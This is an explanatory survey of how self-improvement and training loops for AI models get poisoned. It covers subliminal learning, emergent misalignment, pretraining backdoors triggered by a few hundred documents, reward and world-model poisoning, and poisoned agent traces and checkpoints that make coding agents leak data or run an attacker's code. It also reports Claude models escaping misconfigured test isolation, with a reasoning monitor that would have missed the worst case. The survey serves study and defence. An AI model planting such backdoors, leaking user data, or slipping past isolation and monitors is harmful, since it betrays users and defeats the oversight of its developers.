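Inspecting everything a loop produces before training on it doesn't always keep unwanted traits out of the model. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this with an effect they called subliminal learning. They made a teacher model prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers, they trained a student copy of the same model on the lists, and the student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way.

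The mathematical account assumes that the student and teacher start from the same weights. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, on any subject, then tends to move the student towards the teacher's other traits. Self-improvement loops often meet this condition, since each version usually starts from the one that wrote its training data.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues trace it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training. One student model named its teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 50% of answers with the original instructions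 and 13% with blank ones, compared with 9% before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also finds the effect only with low-rank training.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the latest of these studies, partly contradicts the others. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small model of 160 million parameters while training all the weights, so LoRA isn't essential. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and architecture, though it was usually much weaker. A shared starting point therefore still matters a great deal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any comparison model, typically by 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, typically by less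 than one point.

A developer may be able to detect the signal by checking for shifts in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues generated random lists that matched the teacher's only in the frequency of each number, and in the 160-million-parameter models these lists passed on 40–92% of the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that an inherited trait changes a student's weights in nearly the same way whatever task it trains on, and uses this similarity to look for traits nobody has thought to test for.

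Visible faults can spread as well. In emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave widely. Their model was trained only to write insecure code, but it also endorsed rule by AI and extremist politics. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples of one task in one field, such as medical advice, and tested them on other tasks and fields. Bad behaviour spread more easily to the same task in another field than to another task in the same field, so a model that has learned to give bad medical advice is more likely to go wrong on financial advice than on medical summaries.

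Askin and colleagues also tested whether a bad teacher can corrupt a student that trains only on its own writing. The teacher gave harmful answers 83% of the time, and the student did so 7% of the time before training. The student answered harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability it assigned to each word the student had chosen. Afterwards the student gave harmful answers 67% of the time, compared with 58% when it was trained to copy the teacher's filtered text. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the rate was about 25%. In a test on another model, deleting the student's misaligned answers before each update made no difference.

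This result may not carry over to ordinary AI feedback, because an AI judge that gives one score per answer passes on far less information than a teacher that scores every word. Another limitation is that the experiments used LoRA. Still, they show that training can go wrong even when the text looks clean, and that the alignment of whatever supervises the training loop matters more than how the data looks. An attacker who controlled the teacher could exploit this deliberately.

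In this study, misaligned models were easier to repair than aligned models were to damage. Good examples of almost any single task returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior, and so did an aligned teacher. Both remedies require a source that the developer knows is sound.

### How a small contamination grows or dies out

Suppose that one item in a thousand in a training pool is poisoned, so the odds are 1 to 999. If each round of the loop multiplies the odds by a factor $m$, then after $n$ rounds

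$$\text{odds}_n = \frac{m^n}{999}, \qquad \text{share}_n = \frac{\text{odds}_n}{1 + \text{odds}_n}.$$

With $m = 1.5$, poisoned items make up about 5.5% of the pool after ten rounds and half of it after about 17. With $m = 0.8$, their share falls to about 0.01% after ten rounds. The starting share matters much less than whether $m$ is above or below 1.

In a simple loop, three quantities decide the factor:

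$$m = \frac{k_p + g_p a_p}{k_c + g_c a_c}.$$

The subscripts stand for poisoned and clean items. Here $k$ is the share of old items that stay in the pool, $g$ is the number of new items that each old one produces, and $a$ is the share of those new items that the judge accepts. Suppose the loop replaces the whole pool every round, and both kinds of item produce equally many new ones. If the judge accepts 60% of the clean items and 90% of the poisoned ones, $m$ is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A judge that counts happy shoppers might well accept examples of improper refunds at this higher rate. If it accepts 48% of the poisoned items instead, $m$ is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8.

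Keeping old data slows the growth. If every old item stays and produces one candidate, the poisoned share under the more lenient judge grows by a factor of only 1.9/1.6, or about 1.19, per round and reaches 0.56% after ten rounds. Filling a fraction $f$ of each new pool with fresh, trusted examples also helps. While poison is rare, this multiplies $m$ by roughly $1 - f$, so a factor of 1.5 falls below 1 once more than a third of the pool is trusted.

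The factor $m$ need not stay constant in a real loop, especially when the judge learns from the same pool. Suppose $m$ starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.1 each round as the judge learns to accept the poisoned items. After five rounds the odds are still 5% lower than at the start, so an inspector would conclude that the loop was filtering out the poisoned items. After ten rounds the odds are about seven times their starting value.

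## Tampering with the data, simulators and websites an agent learns from

An attacker can poison a self-improvement loop by changing the data, simulators or websites the agent learns from, without tampering with feedback from raters, users or judges.

Suppose the furniture shop buys a delivery robot, which trains in a simulator and later keeps learning from records of its trips. An attacker has four possible targets across the robot and the shop's assistant:

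| Target | What the attacker changes | Example | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Documents or recorded examples that a model trains on | Web pages that teach the assistant to react to a secret phrase | Language models and agents built on them |
| Reward signals | The score that follows an action | A log that understates the value of some deliveries | Mathematical models and simulated tasks |
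| Transitions | The rules by which actions lead to outcomes | A simulator that blocks one road too often | Mostly small simulated tasks |
| World model | The records from which the agent learns to predict outcomes | Trip records with false destinations | Simulated robot control |

### A fixed number of documents

Language models first learn from a large amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier research on poisoning this text measured how much an attacker could poison as a share of the total, such as 0.1%. This made large models look safer, because they train on more text and the same share means more poisoned documents. At about 1,700 tokens per document, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and 155,000 for one with 13 billion, if each is trained on the usual amount of text for its size.

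Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share of poisoned training data is the wrong measure for at least some attacks. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught the models a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

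The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded, and successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

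Larger models see more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn something, and these two effects may roughly cancel. That can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for other behaviours. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

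Gibberish is a nuisance, but an attacker would usually want to do more harm than that. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the experiments do not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. The researchers who ran the experiments also placed the documents directly in the training set. A real attacker would have to publish more than 250 if the developer's filters removed some of them.

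Zhang (2026) closed part of this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by pretraining models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then using clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. The attack worked better on larger models and still sometimes succeeded with 0.0005% of the text poisoned. The 92% rate was achieved with a far larger share of poisoned text than the gibberish backdoor used, so a few hundred poisoned documents may not be enough to make a model run an attacker's command reliably.

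### When clean data dilutes the poison

A saboteur who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different calculation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small language models on text with various poisoned shares $\varepsilon$ and found that the damage approximately followed

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\varepsilon^{a}.$$

$\Delta$ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If the loss changes smoothly with the poisoned share, $a$ should in theory be 2, so cutting the share to a tenth would cut $\Delta$ to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers.

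Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of the information in text. They solve a simplified model in which a parameter $q$ sets how rare the extreme examples are. With $q = 4$, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth reduces the damage by a factor of about 32 if data is plentiful, and by about 4.6 if data grows only in step with the number of things to learn. In both cases, more clean data helps against general sabotage, although it did not help against the backdoors.

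Adding clean data can strengthen a narrow attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which a student model learns from a misaligned teacher. The student showed the unwanted behaviour at a rate of 70% after training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, but only 26% after training on 150,000 of each. With only 500 poisoned examples, however, adding clean ones lowered the rate, and the student needed roughly one poisoned example per batch (the group of examples used in each training step) to learn the trait at all. A developer who suspects poisoning and adds clean data could therefore make the problem better or worse, depending on how many poisoned examples there are, which the developer doesn't know.

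### Making the wrong route look best

The delivery robot's simulator has three states: the depot, a customer's front door and the customer's back door. Each delivery starts at the depot, where the robot chooses between the road and an alley. The road leads to the front door 90% of the time, and otherwise the robot gets stuck at the depot and earns nothing. The alley always leads to the back door. A front-door delivery is worth 10 and a back-door delivery is worth 8. The robot should take the road, because it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and the alley is worth 8.

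An attacker who wants the robot in the alley has two ways to bring this about:

| | Value of the road | Value of the alley |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 8 |
| Record front-door deliveries as worth 8.8 | 0.9 × 8.8 = 7.92 | 8 |
| Make the road fail 21% of the time in the simulator | 0.79 × 10 = 7.9 | 8 |

The first attack changes the rewards and the second changes the transitions. Both make the alley look best without exaggerating its value.

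The attack on rewards also requires little tampering. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 deliveries and takes the road for only 50 of them in total, some before it settles on the alley and some after. About 45 of those trips reach the front door, and the attacker takes 1.2 off the reward for each, a total of 54. The robot makes the other 950 deliveries by the alley, the worse route, and loses an average of 1 in true reward on each, a total of 950.

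Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, worked out when such a cheap attack exists. Its cost over $T$ rounds of training, each with $H$ steps, is

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big|r_{h,t} - \hat{r}_{h,t}\big|,$$

where $r_{h,t}$ is the real reward and $\hat{r}_{h,t}$ is the one the attacker substitutes. They call an environment attackable for a given target policy if the attacker can make the learner follow that policy in nearly all rounds while the average cost per round falls towards zero. This has to work against any learner whose average regret would otherwise vanish.

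Their result covers linear environments, in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and the transitions have a similar form. To test whether such an environment is attackable, they look for false weights that meet three conditions:

- In every state the target policy visits, its action looks better than any alternative by at least a margin $\varepsilon$.
- The rewards for the target policy's own actions stay true.
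- The false weights are no larger than real ones could be.

An environment is attackable if the largest achievable margin is positive. Otherwise, it is what Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call intrinsically robust. The second condition on the attack limits how much tampering it needs, because the attacker changes nothing once the learner complies.

Robustness comes from actions that share features. Suppose the robot can carry one chair or two, worth 0.4 and 0.8, and the attacker wants it to carry one at a time. If the robot keeps a separate estimate for each load, the attacker can report two-chair trips as worth 0, which puts one chair ahead by a margin of 0.4. But if the robot assumes that reward is proportional to the number of chairs, the true reward for one chair fixes the estimate for two at 0.8. The margin is then 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so an attack that needs little tampering is impossible.

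The attacker can still succeed in a robust environment if the total amount of corruption grows in proportion to $T$. This limits the protection, since someone who controls the simulator might be able to falsify rewards indefinitely. But the result distinguishes cases that the theorem about mirror worlds treats as the same, because that theorem puts no limit on corruption.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied their test to standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, using learned linear approximations. Environments that the test classed as robust were much harder to poison. But they caution that the guarantee applies to the approximation and may not hold in the original environment. The assumption that protects the robot in the chair example is also useful only if it is true. If a second chair really made the robot tip over, a robot that assumed proportional rewards would learn the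 wrong lesson even without an attack.

### False predictions about the world

Some agents plan by simulating possible actions in a world model, a network that has learned to predict the next state from the current state and an action. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider a developer who trains a world model on general data and then periodically updates it with records from a deployed robot. The attacker can change the recorded next state in a limited share of those records, perhaps through a compromised logging service, but leaves the actions and rewards unchanged.

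In the three-state example, suppose the robot has logged 100 trips by road, of which 90 reached the front door. If an attacker relabels 11 of those arrivals as failures, the robot predicts a success rate of 79% and takes the alley. The road, the simulator and the rewards are sound, and only the robot's prediction is wrong.

Realistic plans have many steps, so small errors can add up. If each predicted step is off by one centimetre in the same direction, the robot's predicted position is off by 20 centimetres after 20 steps, which may be enough to make a blocked gap between two shelves look passable. Hu and colleagues' attack searches for errors that lead to bad plans but are close in size to the model's ordinary mistakes.

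Poisoning a small share of the records caused large drops in performance in tests on two kinds of world model, using simulated control tasks that included robot-arm and muscle-control problems. Several methods for filtering suspicious records, training robustly or monitoring the finished model failed to stop the attack, but none had been adapted to it.

In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker knew the model's design, its starting weights and how the developer would update it, whereas Shahriar and colleagues found that most attacks on language-model agents succeed without any access to the model's internals. Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not know the exact weights or the robot's later task. Their attacker wanted only to reduce performance. Steering the robot towards one chosen behaviour might be harder, because there may be no plausible-looking world model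 that leads to it.

### Poisoned records of a teacher agent

Language-model agents often learn from traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Recording people is expensive, so developers record a strong teacher agent using websites or software tools, then train a smaller student on its traces. A planted web page can already corrupt one assistant's memory. If a teacher visits that page while being recorded, training on the trace can corrupt the student's weights and affect everyone who uses the student.

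In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this with student models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The two sets of tasks were using a retailer's customer-service tools and browsing websites. The backdoor made the student send private information about the user or the task to an outside server. In the first version of the attack, the attacker adds poisoned traces directly to the training set. In the second, the attacker controls only a tool or some web pages, and hides instructions there that mislead the teacher.

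| Tasks | How the poison got in | Poisoned examples | Share | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Directly | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Customer service | Directly | 80 | 2% | 1% |
| Customer service | Directly | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| Web browsing | Directly | 454 | 1% | 99% |
| Customer service | Through a tool | 200 | 5% | 100% |
| Web browsing | Through web pages | 1,242 | 2.3% | 92% |

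The jump from 1% to 97% came from adding 20 examples, so testing a slightly less poisoned model would have given almost no warning. The web traces also had to pass two other AI models, one that inferred each trace's goal and one that kept only the traces that made sense. These models checked whether the traces were good demonstrations, and a trace can complete its task while also leaking data.

In the two results for tampered surroundings, the trigger was the same hidden instruction that had misled the teacher. A student without the poisoned training still obeyed it in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. Tampering with the surroundings therefore made an existing weakness much worse, whereas the direct version of the attack created a new association with harmless-looking text.

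Poisoned training still improved the student agents' performance on their tasks. In customer service, success on the real task rose from 23% before training to 44% after training on traces from the compromised tool. A developer who judged the update by task success would have released it. When the attacker instead tried to send the browsing agent to another website, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which a developer would probably notice.

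Boisvert and colleagues then tested whether ordinary further training would remove the backdoor. They trained heavily poisoned customer-service models on up to 5,000 clean examples, and the leak rate stayed above 90%. In a separate test on a less heavily poisoned model, reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks raised task success from 35% to 45% but barely changed the leak rate, which went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so the model never lost reward for leaking.

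### Datasets and models from strangers

Even a careful developer may start from something another party has poisoned. Many developers train on a downloaded dataset or start from a downloaded checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code on a user's machine.

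In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how well an attack through a checkpoint can work. Their attacker fine-tunes an open model for coding and publishes it, then has no control over who uses it or how. When the agent reads a file containing a trigger, it deletes the user's work, leaks the user's commands or lets the attacker connect to the machine, depending on the version of the attack.

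The tests used models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. With one poisoned example for every four clean ones, the attack succeeded in 33–63% of tests on unfamiliar code. With one for every two, it succeeded in 84–95%. Both ratios require far more poisoned data than 250 documents. An attacker who controls the whole training process has no reason to use less, but does need somebody to download the model.

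The poisoned training at first made both models worse at coding. The smaller model's score on a test of terminal tasks fell from 31.0 to 24.1. A short period of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks then raised the score to 35.6, above the original, while the attack's success rate rose slightly to 96.2%. A user comparing scores on that test would have preferred the poisoned version. The larger model's score fell from 40.9 to 35.8 and recovered only to 36.5. Syros and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to tasks that ran out of time, and without those tasks the larger model also beat its original score.

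The attack's success depended partly on the software that connects the model to the user's computer. In a separate comparison, the smaller model's backdoor worked in 97% of tests with Claude Code, the program used to produce its training examples, but in 74% with Pi and 37% with OpenAI's Codex. A company that tested the model in one program and used it in another could miss most of the danger. Syros and colleagues also built a version that never activated outside its intended program.

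An attacker who can edit a checkpoint may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how changing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent a hidden malicious behaviour. Frontier agents detected these edits as anomalies in the weights. A backdoor introduced through ordinary training may be harder to find this way, because training changes many weights even when the data is clean.

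## The argument that retraining will correct mistakes in time

A developer who keeps retraining a released system can hope to correct each ordinary mistake soon after it appears, because such mistakes come up in the new data, unlike the trigger of a backdoor that survives further training. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described conditions that would justify this hope, and called the setting low-stakes.

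### The low-stakes setting

Decisions are low-stakes if no small group of them matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant has only ever dealt with lamps, and the shop starts selling sofas. The assistant will handle sofas badly at first, but if each mistake does little harm, the shop can put up with the mistakes and train the assistant on the new requests.

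In Christiano's formal version, an AI system makes $T$ decisions in a row. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system chooses $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as intended from then on. The most that one choice can change this utility is $\rho$, and $k$ is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by an amount of order

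$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

The square root comes from the theory of online learning, in which a system acts, observes its loss (the cost of what it did), adjusts and repeats. If the adjustments are small, the system takes a long time to leave a bad starting point, and if they are large, it overreacts to each example. For gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the regret is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2},$$

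where $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best fixed weights and $G$ is the steepest slope of the loss. The best step size makes this $DG\sqrt{T}$. The proof requires convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano thought a similar guarantee reasonable to expect if training can easily find the aligned behaviour.

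Christiano made the low-stakes assumption openly, to isolate one part of the alignment problem. It lets researchers focus on finding a good objective and set aside how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations, since the system will soon train on those too. He did not expect the assumption to hold everywhere, and he warned that even where it does, AI systems could do great harm through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

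The argument also depends on an accurate objective and a training process that nobody can corrupt quickly. Christiano was thinking of AI systems that interfere with their own training, but a person who falsifies the feedback violates the same condition.

To see how much this matters, let $\rho = 1$ and $k = 100$, ignore constants, and take the total at stake to be $T$. With honest feedback, the bound is then $100/\sqrt{T}$ of the total. Now suppose that somebody reverses the feedback on a fixed 5% of decisions, always of the same kind, such as late refund requests. The assistant learns to get those wrong and loses 1 on each, which adds 5% at every value of $T$:

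| Decisions | Bound with honest feedback | Bound with feedback reversed on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | No guarantee |
| 1 million | 10% | 15% |
| 100 million | 1% | 6% |
| 10 billion | 0.1% | 5.1% |

More frequent retraining lowers $k$, which shrinks one part of the loss. It doesn't reduce the other part, the 5%, because the retraining itself teaches the assistant the wrong answer.

The delay $k$ is measured in decisions, not hours, so it can also be large even when retraining is frequent. Cursor's code-completion model, for example, can handle about 33 million requests in one two-hour training cycle.

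### Retraining as part of a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses Christiano's argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the paper's example, an AI company does AI research with a slightly superhuman agent, which might sabotage the work, perhaps by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer, a model that simulates human judges picks the winner, and training rewards the winner.

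The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, let the agent work on it for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the datacentre. They use debate to assess every action the agent takes, and retrain the agent on the results every $k$ steps. A checking model also debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

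The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do noticeably better by changing its strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Retraining during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

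Buhl and colleagues list the assumptions behind these claims. The agent must not withhold good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. The debate rules must prevent a debater from winning with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find. The human judgements must be free of large systematic errors, and the datacentre must be secure. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human judgements to be among the hardest parts, and say the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

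Random errors by the judges should wash out in training, but systematic ones remain. A version of the bound in a footnote makes this explicit:

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho \varepsilon' T).$$

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, like the 5% in the table. The systematic errors that Buhl and colleagues discuss come mainly from human biases and from a simulated judge that misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Human judges bribed to favour one kind of answer would also cause systematic errors.

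The fourth claim depends on the number of bad actions in a single run. Suppose that sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions in one run, that a run has 10,000 actions, and that the error rate is 0.1%. The expected number of bad actions is 10, and if errors are independent, 50 are extremely unlikely. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes 1,000 bad actions in the hundredth has the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that every error does as much harm as it could, so the timing of errors matters a great deal. They also warn that retraining may make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions to succeed.

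Recent security incidents give some reason to doubt the isolation. In September 2026 Anthropic analysed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package the model had published. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. These were tests of hacking skill with the usual safeguards off, so they don't show how often a research datacentre would fail in this way.

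One of the four incidents took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. The delay in correcting a mistake includes the time it takes to discover it. Anthropic also found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, notes that OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem nine days earlier, after several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment.

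### Hostile conditions and false reports

Many guarantees in online learning theory hold even if an opponent chooses every loss, so they don't seem to need a benign environment. Suppose a shop picks one of two couriers each day and learns from how late the parcels arrive. An opponent may block roads to make either courier late on any day. A good algorithm still ensures that the total delay is not much worse than if the shop had used only the better courier.

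But the shop has to know how late the parcels really were. If the opponent falsifies the delivery log instead of blocking roads, the guarantee still holds for the delays in the log, but the real delays are the ones that annoy customers.

Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, analyse a learner that faces both problems. In each round the opponent sets the true rewards, the learner chooses an action $a_t$, and the opponent then alters the report. The learner sees

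$$y_t = a_t^{\top}\theta_t + \xi_t + c_t,$$

where $a_t^{\top}\theta_t$ is the true reward, $\xi_t$ is random noise and $c_t$ is the falsification. Regret counts only true rewards. The corruption budget $C$ limits the total size of the falsifications, and since each is at most 1, an opponent who always falsifies by the full amount can corrupt $C$ rounds.

*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) points out that false reports could in principle do harm for longer than the $C$ rounds in which they occur. Suppose a shop uses ten couriers, one who always delivers and nine who never do, and an opponent can falsify 100 reports. The shop receives only reports of failure for its first 500 parcels. At most four couriers can have carried more than 100 of those parcels each, so the good courier may be one of the other six. In that case, the opponent had enough false reports to hide every success,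 and the shop has lost at least 400 parcels.

The same reasoning, applied to any number of couriers, gives a regret of order $dC$, where $d$ is the number of separate things the learner has to find out (here, ten). No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Adding the regret that remains without corruption gives

$$d\sqrt{T} + dC,$$

and the algorithm of Di and Gu matches it up to logarithmic factors. With $d = 10$ and a million rounds, the first term is 1% of the total. A budget of 1,000 adds another 1%, but if the opponent can corrupt 5% of all rounds, the second term is half of everything at stake. The earlier calculation, in which 5% of corrupted feedback cost 5%, was therefore a mild case.

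Researchers took several years to reach this bound. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced the problem for a fixed list of options, with a guarantee that multiplied the ordinary regret by the amount of corruption. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) replaced the multiplication with addition. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for ten options, a million rounds and a corruption budget of 100, the first formula gives over three million, which guarantees nothing, and the second gives about 4,200.

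Both papers assume that the opponent commits to the falsifications before seeing the learner's choice in that round. An opponent who sees the choice first can do more damage. If a learner picks some courier only 1% of the time, standard methods multiply each report about that courier by 100 to make up for the missing ones, so the opponent can save the false reports for the days when that courier is picked. Di and Gu's algorithm limits how much any one report can change the estimates. But it needs to know the budget in advance, and with an unlimited range of actions it would take far too much computation to be practical.

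Learning from comparisons between two answers has a similar bound. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let an opponent see both answers and the honest preference, then flip up to $C$ of the labels. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it is still uncertain, since a false label there would do the most damage. The regret is of order

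$$\frac{d\sqrt{T} + dC}{\kappa}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the smallest amount by which the chance of preferring an answer can change per unit of reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, this rate is 0.25 when two answers are equally good but only about 0.045 when their rewards differ by 3, which makes the bound 5.5 times worse. Di and colleagues also give a version of the bound for when the number of flips is unknown, but the developer must then choose a number of flips to guard against.

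When the learner watches an expert's choices instead of receiving ratings, false information can do less harm. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026) gives a regret bound of order $d + C$, however long learning continues.

Some regret bounds look better still, but may measure regret differently. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proves that for one standard problem the best possible regret grows only with the square root of the corruption. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) explains that some papers calculate regret from the corrupted losses and others from the true ones, and that the two can differ by an amount of order $C$, the total corruption. If $C$ is 10,000, its square root is 100, but converting a bound from corrupted to true losses could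 add something like 10,000. A developer who reads such a guarantee has to check which losses it uses.

In all these results, the corruption becomes negligible over time only if its total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. That condition fails if an opponent falsifies a fixed share of the feedback for as long as the agent keeps learning.

### Opponents who react to the learner

Even when reports are honest, ordinary regret doesn't account for how the opponent might have chosen different losses in response to a different action, because it compares the learner with a fixed action under the losses that actually occurred. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) therefore defines policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost if it had played another sequence of actions and the opponent had reacted to that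 sequence.

Their proof that the two can differ as much as possible is short. Suppose the shop picks its first courier by tossing a coin. If it picks courier A, the opponent makes every later delivery fail, whichever courier the shop uses. If it picks courier B, every delivery succeeds. Both couriers do equally well on any given day, so the ordinary regret is zero. Yet over 1,000 days the shop loses, on average, about 500 deliveries that would have succeeded if it had always used B.

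No algorithm that sees only the results of its own actions can guarantee that policy regret becomes negligible against such an opponent. A guarantee is possible if the opponent reacts only to the last $m$ rounds. The learner then repeats each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, so that past actions can affect only the first $m$ rounds of each batch. If the ordinary regret over $T$ rounds is $R(T)$, the policy regret is at most

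$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

With $R(T) = \sqrt{T}$, a million rounds, $m = 1$ and batches of 100, the bound on policy regret is about 20,100, or 2% of the total, compared with 0.1% for ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues liken a limited memory to an environment that allows rapid recovery from mistakes, which is what low stakes would provide. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that low policy regret doesn't ensure low ordinary regret either.

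An opponent who wants something from the learner can exploit this gap, as Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret falls to zero. Suppose the shop's assistant decides whether to trust or check each refund claim, and always finds out afterwards whether the claim was honest. The payoffs are:

| | Assistant trusts | Assistant checks |
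|---|---|---|
| Honest claim | Shop 1, claimant 0 | Shop 0, claimant 0 |
| False claim | Shop −1, claimant 1 | Shop 0, claimant −1 |

A fraudster whose claims are false 49% of the time gains 0.49 per claim if the assistant trusts every claim. The shop earns 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 per claim, which is more than the 0 it would earn by checking every claim. A no-regret assistant therefore learns to trust the fraudster, and its regret is zero even though almost half of the refunds go to false claims. If the shop instead announced that it would check 51% of claims at random, the fraudster would lose an average of 0.02 on each false claim. The fraudster would then do better by being honest, and the shop would earn 0.49 per claim.

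Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an opponent can get nearly as much from a no-regret learner as from committing to a strategy in advance and letting the learner respond. In the refund game, that amount is 0.5 per claim, which is also the most the fraudster can get because the assistant has only two actions.

With three or more actions, the opponent can sometimes get more from learners that favour the action with the best total so far, as several popular algorithms do. The opponent can build up a good record for one action, then exploit the learner until the new losses outweigh that record. A learner can prevent this extra gain by meeting a stronger condition called no swap regret, which requires it to have no regret over the rounds in which it chose each action, taken separately. The opponent would still keep the first kind of advantage and get about 0.5 per claim from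 the assistant.

### Rare and frequent poisoning

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a model can recover if an attacker poisons some of the tasks it learns from. At each task $t$, the model chooses new weights by

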